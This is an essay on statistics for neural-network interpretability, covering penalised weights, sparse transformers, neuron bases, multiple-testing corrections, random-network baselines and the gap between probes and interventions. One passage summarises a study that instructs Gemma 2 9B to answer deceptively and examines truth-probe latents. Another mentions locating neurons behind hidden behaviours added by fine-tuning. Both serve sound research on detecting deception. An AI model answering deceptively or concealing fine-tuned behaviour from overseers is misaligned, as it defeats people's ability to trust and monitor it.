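| 1,000 | 100 | 0.054 |

The last two rows assume that every SAE's probe uses the same texts, so averaging does not reduce the 0.05 that comes from them.

To estimate the total with a bootstrap, the researcher draws both SAEs and texts with replacement, refits a probe for each drawn SAE on the drawn texts, and averages the results. Delisle and Tan similarly resampled seeds and evaluation articles together to check their finding about important latents. With only a few SAEs, the interval needs the same kind of small-sample correction as with a few templates.

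### Why penalised network weights lack a unique target

The Lasso theorems require a penalised criterion with a single minimum and an invertible information matrix $L$. Networks with hidden units generally meet neither condition, so the theorems generally do not apply when a researcher adds $\lambda\sum|w|$ to a network's training loss and interprets the remaining weights instead of separate features.

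Weights change between training runs partly because hidden units have no natural order. If we swap two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function and the penalty stays the same. Ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orders. Suppose two units have incoming weights of 3 and −1, and each training run puts them in a random order. Across runs, the first unit's weight averages 1 with a standard deviation of 2, but neither unit has a weight of 1 in any run.

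Rescaling causes a different problem. A ReLU unit passes on positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As Paulo and Belrose note, multiplying its input by a positive number and dividing its output by the same number changes nothing. A unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 multiplies a positive input by 6, and so does one with weights of 1 and 6. For an input of 1 and a noise variance of one, the information matrix for the first pair is

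$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 6 \\ 6 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det L = 9\times 4 - 6\times 6 = 0 .$$

More data from the same network would not help, because every positive input gives a multiple of this matrix. The L1 penalty does fix the scale, since the sum of two positive weights with a product of 6 is smallest when both are $\sqrt6$. But the likelihood is still the same for all the pairs, and swapping does not change the penalty.

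The penalty can also create extra minima. Suppose a unit with incoming weight $w$ and outgoing weight $a$ receives an input of 1 and should produce 6. With positive weights and a penalty of 1, training minimises

$$\tfrac12(6-aw)^2 + |w| + |a| .$$

The best solution is $w = a = 2.36$, where the criterion is 4.8, but $w = a = 0$ is also a local minimum, with a value of 18. Increasing both weights together from zero raises the criterion to 18.2 before lowering it, because the penalty grows faster than their product at first. Gradient descent returns to zero if both weights start at 0.1, and reaches the best solution if both start at 1. A zero weight may therefore result from where training started, even when a nonzero weight would be much better. A Lasso with a single coefficient $b$ in place of $aw$ has only one minimum, at $b = 5$.

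Statisticians have worked around some of these problems. In 2021, Sun, Song and Liang proposed a Bayesian method for sparse networks that treats networks as equivalent if they differ only by such rearrangements. They prove that it can find the right set of connections if that set is identifiable and other conditions hold. Horel and Giesecke's 2020 significance test for neural networks uses the average squared slope of the network's output with respect to an input variable, rather than individual weights. Renumbering the hidden units does not change this average.

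### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. After each training step, they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Theorems about the Lasso would not describe these weights even if the network were a linear regression, because the training limits the number of nonzero weights rather than applying an L1 penalty to their size.

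The sparsity makes the networks much easier to study. For 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with a similar training loss. One circuit closes a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head then copies the type to the end of the string.

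*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. An interpretable weight may still not reappear when training is repeated. Its explanation describes a connection in one trained network, and another run could have the same connection between differently numbered neurons or solve the task another way.

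Gao and colleagues give some evidence that applies beyond a single network. A second circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. This suggests that a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. The researchers could test this prediction in other networks without matching neurons or weights, although a shared mistake doesn't prove that the networks share a mechanism.

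The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, so training many of them to measure variation between runs would be practical only at a small scale.

### Using the network's own neurons

A simpler way to avoid variation between SAEs is to use a language model's neurons, the hidden units in its multilayer-perceptron (MLP) layers, as features instead. Several recent studies argue that these neurons are good enough. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents.

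Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that researchers had misread the standard evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata preliminarily estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function when their positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published in November 2026. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

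Researchers still dispute how simple the neurons are. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one Qwen model and found that its loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the loss to 23 models and found that larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest.

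For confidence intervals, however, it matters more that the neurons are fixed than that they are simple. In a given network, neuron 4,012 of a layer always has the same activation for the same text. Its coefficient in a specified probe therefore has a definite value to estimate, even if the neuron responds to several unrelated things. In the invented example, the 0.20 from SAE seeds disappears, and an interval based on new texts is enough for a claim about that network's neurons. The probe still has thousands of correlated features, so the earlier problems with the Lasso remain.

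Using fixed neurons does not remove the variation between networks. If an estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05 across texts and 0.15 across training runs, the total standard deviation is 0.158. An interval from one network is then about three times too narrow for a claim about networks trained in the same way. After retraining from new random weights, a neuron's number no longer identifies the corresponding neuron, so the researcher again has to match neurons between networks or choose a quantity that needs no matching.

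Fine-tuning is an easier case because it continues from existing weights and keeps the numbering, so each neuron can be matched to the same neuron in the original model, even though its function may have changed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare these matched neurons to find the ones behind hidden behaviours that fine-tuning added.

Neurons in networks of different sizes may have no one-to-one match. Cammarata trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found understandable neurons in all of them, but the neurons in larger networks represented more specific concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. A coefficient for the small network's car neuron would correspond to a group of coefficients for the large one.

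## From a nonzero coefficient to a claim about the network

A confidence interval for a probe coefficient describes how a feature and a label are associated in a population of texts. Researchers often want to claim more, for example that the network uses the feature. Such a claim is about what would happen if the feature had a different value, and an interval from a probe can't establish it, however narrow. The table lists the claims between these two for an SAE latent and a label such as "complains about a price".

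| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The latent predicts the label in the texts studied | The fitted coefficient |
| It predicts the label in new texts from the same source | An interval that allows for selection, related texts and the number of latents tested |
| It predicts the label in texts from another source | A test on texts from that source |
| The association depends on what the network learned | The same analysis of networks with random weights |
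| The latent affects the network's output | An experiment that changes the latent |
| The latent is part of a particular mechanism | Experiments on how the network computes it and which later components respond to it |

An association that is real in one source of texts can be unhelpful in another. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. Its eight candidate latents included one for mentions of living rooms and another that, according to an automatic description, responds to materials for scientific experiments. When the researchers kept only the most relevant latent, the probe's AUC on sentences in other languages rose by 0.024. A confidence interval for the science latent's coefficient could still exclude zero and be valid for the English sentences.

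*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability claims by Judea Pearl's "ladder" of association, intervention and counterfactuals. A counterfactual claim is about one particular run, such as whether a different prompt would have changed the answer. Probe coefficients belong on the lowest rung, association. ContextCite's coefficients belong on the second, intervention, because the researcher deletes sentences and records the effect. But deleting sentences changes the document, so it doesn't identify which components of the network matter.

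### Thousands of intervals at once

If none of 16,384 latents were related to a label, exact 90% intervals would still exclude zero for about 1,640 of them. An analyst who searches all the latents therefore needs a stricter rule than "the interval excludes zero".

The Bonferroni correction divides the total error rate by the number of tests. For 16,384 latents and a total error rate of 10%, each interval must miss its target with probability at most 0.0000061, so it extends 4.52 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.645. The chance that any irrelevant latent passes is at most 10%, however strongly the latents are correlated. Holm's version applies a slightly weaker threshold after each latent passes and keeps the same guarantee.

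False-discovery control allows some errors but limits their share. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses p-values, where a latent's p-value is the probability of an estimate at least as far from zero if its true coefficient were zero. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m},$$

and keeps the first $k$ latents. On average over repeated studies, at most a share $q$ of the latents on the list are irrelevant. This holds if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows any dependence, but it divides $q$ by about 10.3 when there are 16,384 tests.

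Suppose that 100 of the 16,384 latents have true coefficients of five standard errors, the others have true coefficients of zero, and the estimates are independent and normal. The rules would give roughly these results on average:

| Rule, at 10% | Relevant latents found | Irrelevant latents included |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 90% intervals | 100 | 1,628 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 94 | 10 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 83 | 0.8 |
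| Bonferroni | 68 | 0.1 |

After a Bonferroni correction, the researcher can say that every latent on the list is associated with the label, and will be right in at least 90% of studies. After Benjamini–Hochberg, the researcher can say that about nine in ten are. This is weaker support for any one latent, especially one that barely passed. In their paper on *xplainfi*, a software package for measuring feature importance, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) recommend false-discovery control for exploratory work and stricter control, such as Bonferroni, for confirming a hypothesis.

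The latents that pass also need wider intervals, because the analyst selected them for having estimates far from zero. With the correction Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed in 2005, the intervals for the 104 latents that pass Benjamini–Hochberg in the example would extend 3.4 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

These corrections are hard to combine with a simple bootstrap because they need far more refits than the 1,000 or so that analysts usually run. A 90% Bonferroni interval for 16,384 latents depends on the most extreme 1 in 327,680 refits at each end. Analysts can instead use a normal approximation for unpenalised estimates, or bootstrap the largest error among all the coefficients, as in the simultaneous methods above. The second option needs only the 90th percentile of that error, which 1,000 refits are enough to estimate well.

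*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* uses knockoffs instead. For each latent, the researcher generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no relation to the label once the real latents are known. The researcher can then fit a single Lasso to the latents and their copies together. Let $W_j$ be the absolute coefficient of latent $j$ minus that of its copy. An irrelevant latent is as likely to have a negative $W_j$ as a positive one, so the researcher can count the large negative values to estimate how many of the large positive ones come from irrelevant latents. If 100 latents have $W_j$ above some cutoff and 9 have $W_j$ below minus that cutoff, the estimated share of false discoveries is $(1+9)/100$, or 10%.

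Knockoffs don't require knowing the distribution of the Lasso's errors, so they avoid the problem with the kink at zero. But the researcher has to know how the latents vary together. The usual construction assumes that the latents are normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when they are zero for most texts. Knockoffs also produce a list of latents, without an interval for any coefficient.

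### Probing networks that have learned nothing

Correcting for multiple tests removes associations that arise by chance, but not real associations that have nothing to do with what the network learned. To detect the latter, researchers repeat the analysis in a setting where there is nothing of interest to find.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced an early version of this idea, the control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the part-of-speech tags minus its accuracy on the random tags.

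| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes have almost the same accuracy on the real task, but the neural network could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising words. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%, compared with 96.6% on the second) but more selective on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first).

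*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags reflects only the probe. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random tags, even though other tests suggested it was more selective than the alternatives. The objection is partly convincing because activations contain information about which word is present, which is all the control task requires. Control tasks are therefore best used to compare probes on the same activations.

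*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* randomises the network instead of the labels. In its first demonstration, the researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the language model BERT with random weights, and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then correlated sentiment with each principal component (a direction along which the activations vary) in each layer. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

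The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect the weak correlations would not survive a correction. The probe's accuracy is harder to attribute to chance, because even with random weights, the activations depend on which words are in the sentence, and words such as "terrible" predict sentiment. The probe therefore detects a real association that BERT's training did not produce.

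The paper therefore proposes a test against random networks. The researcher computes some measure $T$, such as a probe's accuracy, for the trained network and for $B$ networks with random weights. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or 0.04. The smallest possible value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for 100. A random network would still pass a 5% test up to 5% of the time, although the paper says that no dead salmons can remain after this test if all the weights are random.

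With 100 random networks per experiment, the results were:

- For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. None was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the advantage of training seemed to grow in later layers.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, the researchers used Pythia 160M and kept its trained word embeddings while randomising the later layers. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. This fell to about 38% after the random layers, while the trained layers improved on the embeddings slightly.

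According to the paper, the other layers in the part-of-speech experiment do contain information about parts of speech. Much of it is already in the word embeddings and remains after passing through random layers. The test measures what training added, so a researcher who only wants to know whether a layer contains the information doesn't need the test. Randomizing the network but keeping the trained embeddings, as in the geography experiment, tests what the later layers add. Shuffling the labels tests whether there is any association at all.

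This test suits a single measure much better than thousands of coefficients. With 100 random networks, no layer could pass a Bonferroni-corrected 5% test over BERT's 12 layers, because that requires a p-value of 0.0042 or less. The same correction at the 10% level over 16,384 latents would require at least 163,839 random networks. Also, no latent in a random network corresponds to latent 4,012 in the trained one, for the same reason that latents don't match across seeds. Testing the accuracy of the whole sparse probe, or the number of latents that pass a false-discovery rule, is more practical.

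A latent's written description can't replace such a test. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, some with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to judge which marked words activated the latent. In many settings, especially for the larger models, the explanations scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

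Latents in random networks, however, tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, whereas those in trained networks became less tied to specific tokens in later layers. A latent that responds only to the word "overpriced" would be easy to explain and would predict complaints about prices, but it could exist in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained networks with random ones and using better measures of how abstract a latent is.

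Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. One baseline fixes the encoder vectors at random values, and another fixes the decoder vectors. A third is only partly random, because it lets the decoder vectors turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting directions. These baselines scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of editing the network's behaviour, compared with 0.72. A latent can therefore be a useful predictor even if its direction is largely arbitrary.

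### What a bootstrap interval can detect

*The Dead Salmons* distinguishes four ways an interpretability finding can fail, and a bootstrap over texts helps with only part of one of them.

| Failure | Meaning | What a bootstrap over texts does |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the data, seed or settings, or the analyst ignored multiple tests | Measures the variation from sampling texts |
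| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | Gives an interval for the best bad fit |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | May hide the alternatives |
| Mismatch | The measured quantity is not the one in the claim | Nothing |

The researcher can extend the bootstrap to cover variation across seeds by retraining the SAE, and can correct for multiple tests. To detect misspecification, the researcher also needs a measure of fit alongside the interval. In the two-source example, the intervals for the slopes became very narrow even though the linear equation was wrong for every mask.

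*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers non-identifiability the most fundamental failure. Its simplest example is a network that copies a binary input $X$ to two components, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. Removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so a circuit with only $A$ and a circuit with only $B$ both reproduce the network's behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size.

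A Lasso would have the same difficulty. If it predicts the output from $A$ and $B$, it can put all the weight on $A$, put it all on $B$, or split it between them in any proportion, with the same fit and the same penalty. Software that starts every coefficient at zero and updates them one at a time would put all the weight on whichever column came first in every bootstrap refit. The interval for $A$ could then be narrow and far from zero, while $B$ always got a coefficient of exactly zero. If the column order were reversed, $B$ would get that interval and $A$ would get the zeros.

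Intervening on the components would help separate the competing explanations, but collecting more texts would not. Setting either $A$ or $B$ to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, and only the explanation that includes both components predicts this. In a large network, however, researchers rarely know in advance which interventions will separate the explanations.

The last failure, claiming something other than what was measured, is the most relevant to probes. A researcher measures whether a probe can predict a concept from the activations and then reports that the network computes or uses the concept, but testing that claim requires changing the activations.

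### Changing the feature

The probe's own output is the wrong thing to measure in such an experiment. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) removes the latents with the largest probe coefficients and records how the probe's predictions change. In a linear probe, removing a latent changes the output by the coefficient times the latent's value, so a large change follows from the arithmetic. The paper therefore makes no causal claim about the words the language model produces.

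*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. The researchers told an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true, and studied a truth probe that is a single direction in the activations. They ranked 16,384 latents by how closely their decoder vectors aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the network's choice between "True" and "False" was to each latent. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one.

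They then removed 16 latents at a time:

| Latents removed | Answers that changed | Relative change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by a sparse mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The latents most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output more than those high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. This is good evidence that alignment with a probe is a poor guide to what the network uses, but weaker evidence against Lasso coefficients, because alignment ignores how active a latent is. The sparse mask in the first row accounts for activity and uses an L1 penalty to reproduce the probe's output with few latents. It resembles a sparse probe more than the alignment ranking does, and it had the largest effect on the answers.

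The direction of the changes also limits what the researchers can claim. In one test on 800 statements, removing 16 latents that were high in both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These latents push the network towards "True", so the experiment didn't find latents that turn deception on or off.

Tiwari and colleagues left an ordinary logistic probe out of their main analysis because its weights depended too much on the regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Its training accuracy was between 98% and 100% at every setting. But of the 30 features with the largest weights in the unpenalised probe, about 23 remained in the top 30 with light regularisation, 18 with more, and only 4 with the most. A confidence interval computed at any one setting, even a narrow one, would not show this dependence on regularisation.

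Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found an even sharper separation for toxicity in Gemma 2 2B. They traced which learned features contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which to the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and changed none of the predicted tokens. Removing those that contributed only to the next token changed every predicted token but left the score at 101.8.

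The separation was less clear for truthfulness. Removing the probe's features changed a quarter of the tokens in Gemma, and in Llama 3.2 1B it didn't even lower the probe's score. The next token is also a narrow measure of use, because a network might detect a toxic quotation and use that information only several sentences later.

Evidence from probes sometimes agrees with evidence from interventions. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gender-associated language, found that probes detected differences in wording best in an early layer, and that replacing activations in the early layers changed the output most. But replacing a layer's activations doesn't isolate the features the probe used, so the agreement supports a claim about layers, not about a coefficient.

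An experiment that finds no effect can mislead too. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a network that stores the same value twice, as $h = (y, y)$. If a probe uses only the first copy, removing its direction leaves the second intact, and a new probe recovers $y$ perfectly. In small networks trained to track brackets and similar patterns, refitted probes recovered their accuracy in almost every case.

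Jiang therefore removed directions repeatedly until a linear probe could no longer find the information. In two pretrained models, this reduced accuracy on the task by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Some representations had looked unimportant when Jiang removed only a single direction. Before claiming that a network doesn't need some information, a researcher should check that a new probe can't recover it after the removal. The method covers only information that a linear probe can read.

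The effect of an intervention is also an estimate, so the bootstrap is useful here too. If removing some latents changes 12.1% of answers to 600 independent statements, a 90% interval runs from about 9.9% to 14.3%. But the statements in Tiwari and colleagues' study come from 12 categories, and in a separate breakdown the share of changed answers ranged from zero in two categories to 24% in another. Computing an interval for new kinds of statement would require resampling whole categories, and that interval would be much wider.

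Even a precisely estimated effect doesn't establish a mechanism. Other components may compensate for a removed latent, or the latent may only pass on a result that the network computed elsewhere. Researchers can support a proposed mechanism by showing how earlier components produce the latent, which later components respond to it, and that the mechanism predicts behaviour on new inputs. Gao and colleagues provided the last kind of evidence when their account of a bracket-counting circuit correctly predicted mistakes on long lists.

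### Objections to the statistical view

Some researchers would say that interpretability needs better methods more than better statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* responds that many of the improvements so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies introduced one at a time. This response is only partly convincing, because Delisle and Tan made far more of the important latents recur across SAEs by adding a penalty, which computing confidence intervals could not have done. But they had to compare repeated training runs to show that the new method was better.

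Another view is that an explanation should be judged by its usefulness. A company that wants to detect complaints about prices needs a probe that works on new texts, and may not care which latents it uses. This is a good reason to drop claims about individual weights, but statistics are still needed. As the paper argues, a benchmark with no baseline or measure of uncertainty can also produce "dead salmons", or spurious findings. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found that most of the apparent advantage of SAE probes disappeared once the competing probes could also use every token.

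The paper largely accepts the objection that exploratory work needs no tests, and says its framework isn't meant for generating hypotheses. This seems right, as long as the researcher doesn't present a pattern as confirmed by the same texts that suggested it. A list of interesting latents can be valuable even if half of them prove irrelevant, provided readers know that this could happen.

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) treat an explanation as a statistic of a function, which reduces a complicated model to a few numbers, much as a mean summarises a dataset. They argue that such a statistic is useful only if it has a clear relationship to a question someone wants to answer. In their view, many attribution methods fail this standard, since they are all presented as measuring which features are "important" but often give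 different answers. They add that people often misread even simple statistics such as p-values and confidence intervals, so it is unsurprising that they also misread more complex ones, for instance by taking an attribution of zero to mean that a feature is irrelevant.

*The Dead Salmons* accepts this account for questions about association, but argues that many interpretability claims are about interventions and need a causal model. The claim that a latent drives an answer is one of them. The two positions are closer for ContextCite, where a least-squares slope measures how much keeping a sentence changes the average logit. That slope is both a descriptive statistic with a clear meaning and the average effect of an intervention. Bordt and colleagues' advice to state the exact question is useful in both cases, and following it takes less work than any of the experiments above.

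### Rewriting a claim

Suppose a researcher uses one set of customer reviews to choose eight latents and decides to focus on latent 4,012, which seems to respond to complaints about prices. The researcher then fits an unpenalised logistic regression on all eight latents to 1,000 new reviews from different customers. The coefficient of latent 4,012, in standard-deviation units, has a 90% bootstrap interval from 0.40 to 0.90. (These numbers are invented.) A paper might report the result like this:

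> The model uses latent 4,012 to recognise complaints about prices.

The interval supports this instead:

> Among reviews from this source, an increase of one standard deviation in latent 4,012 of this autoencoder goes with 1.5 to 2.5 times the odds of a price complaint (90% confidence interval) in the best-fitting logistic regression on all eight chosen latents.
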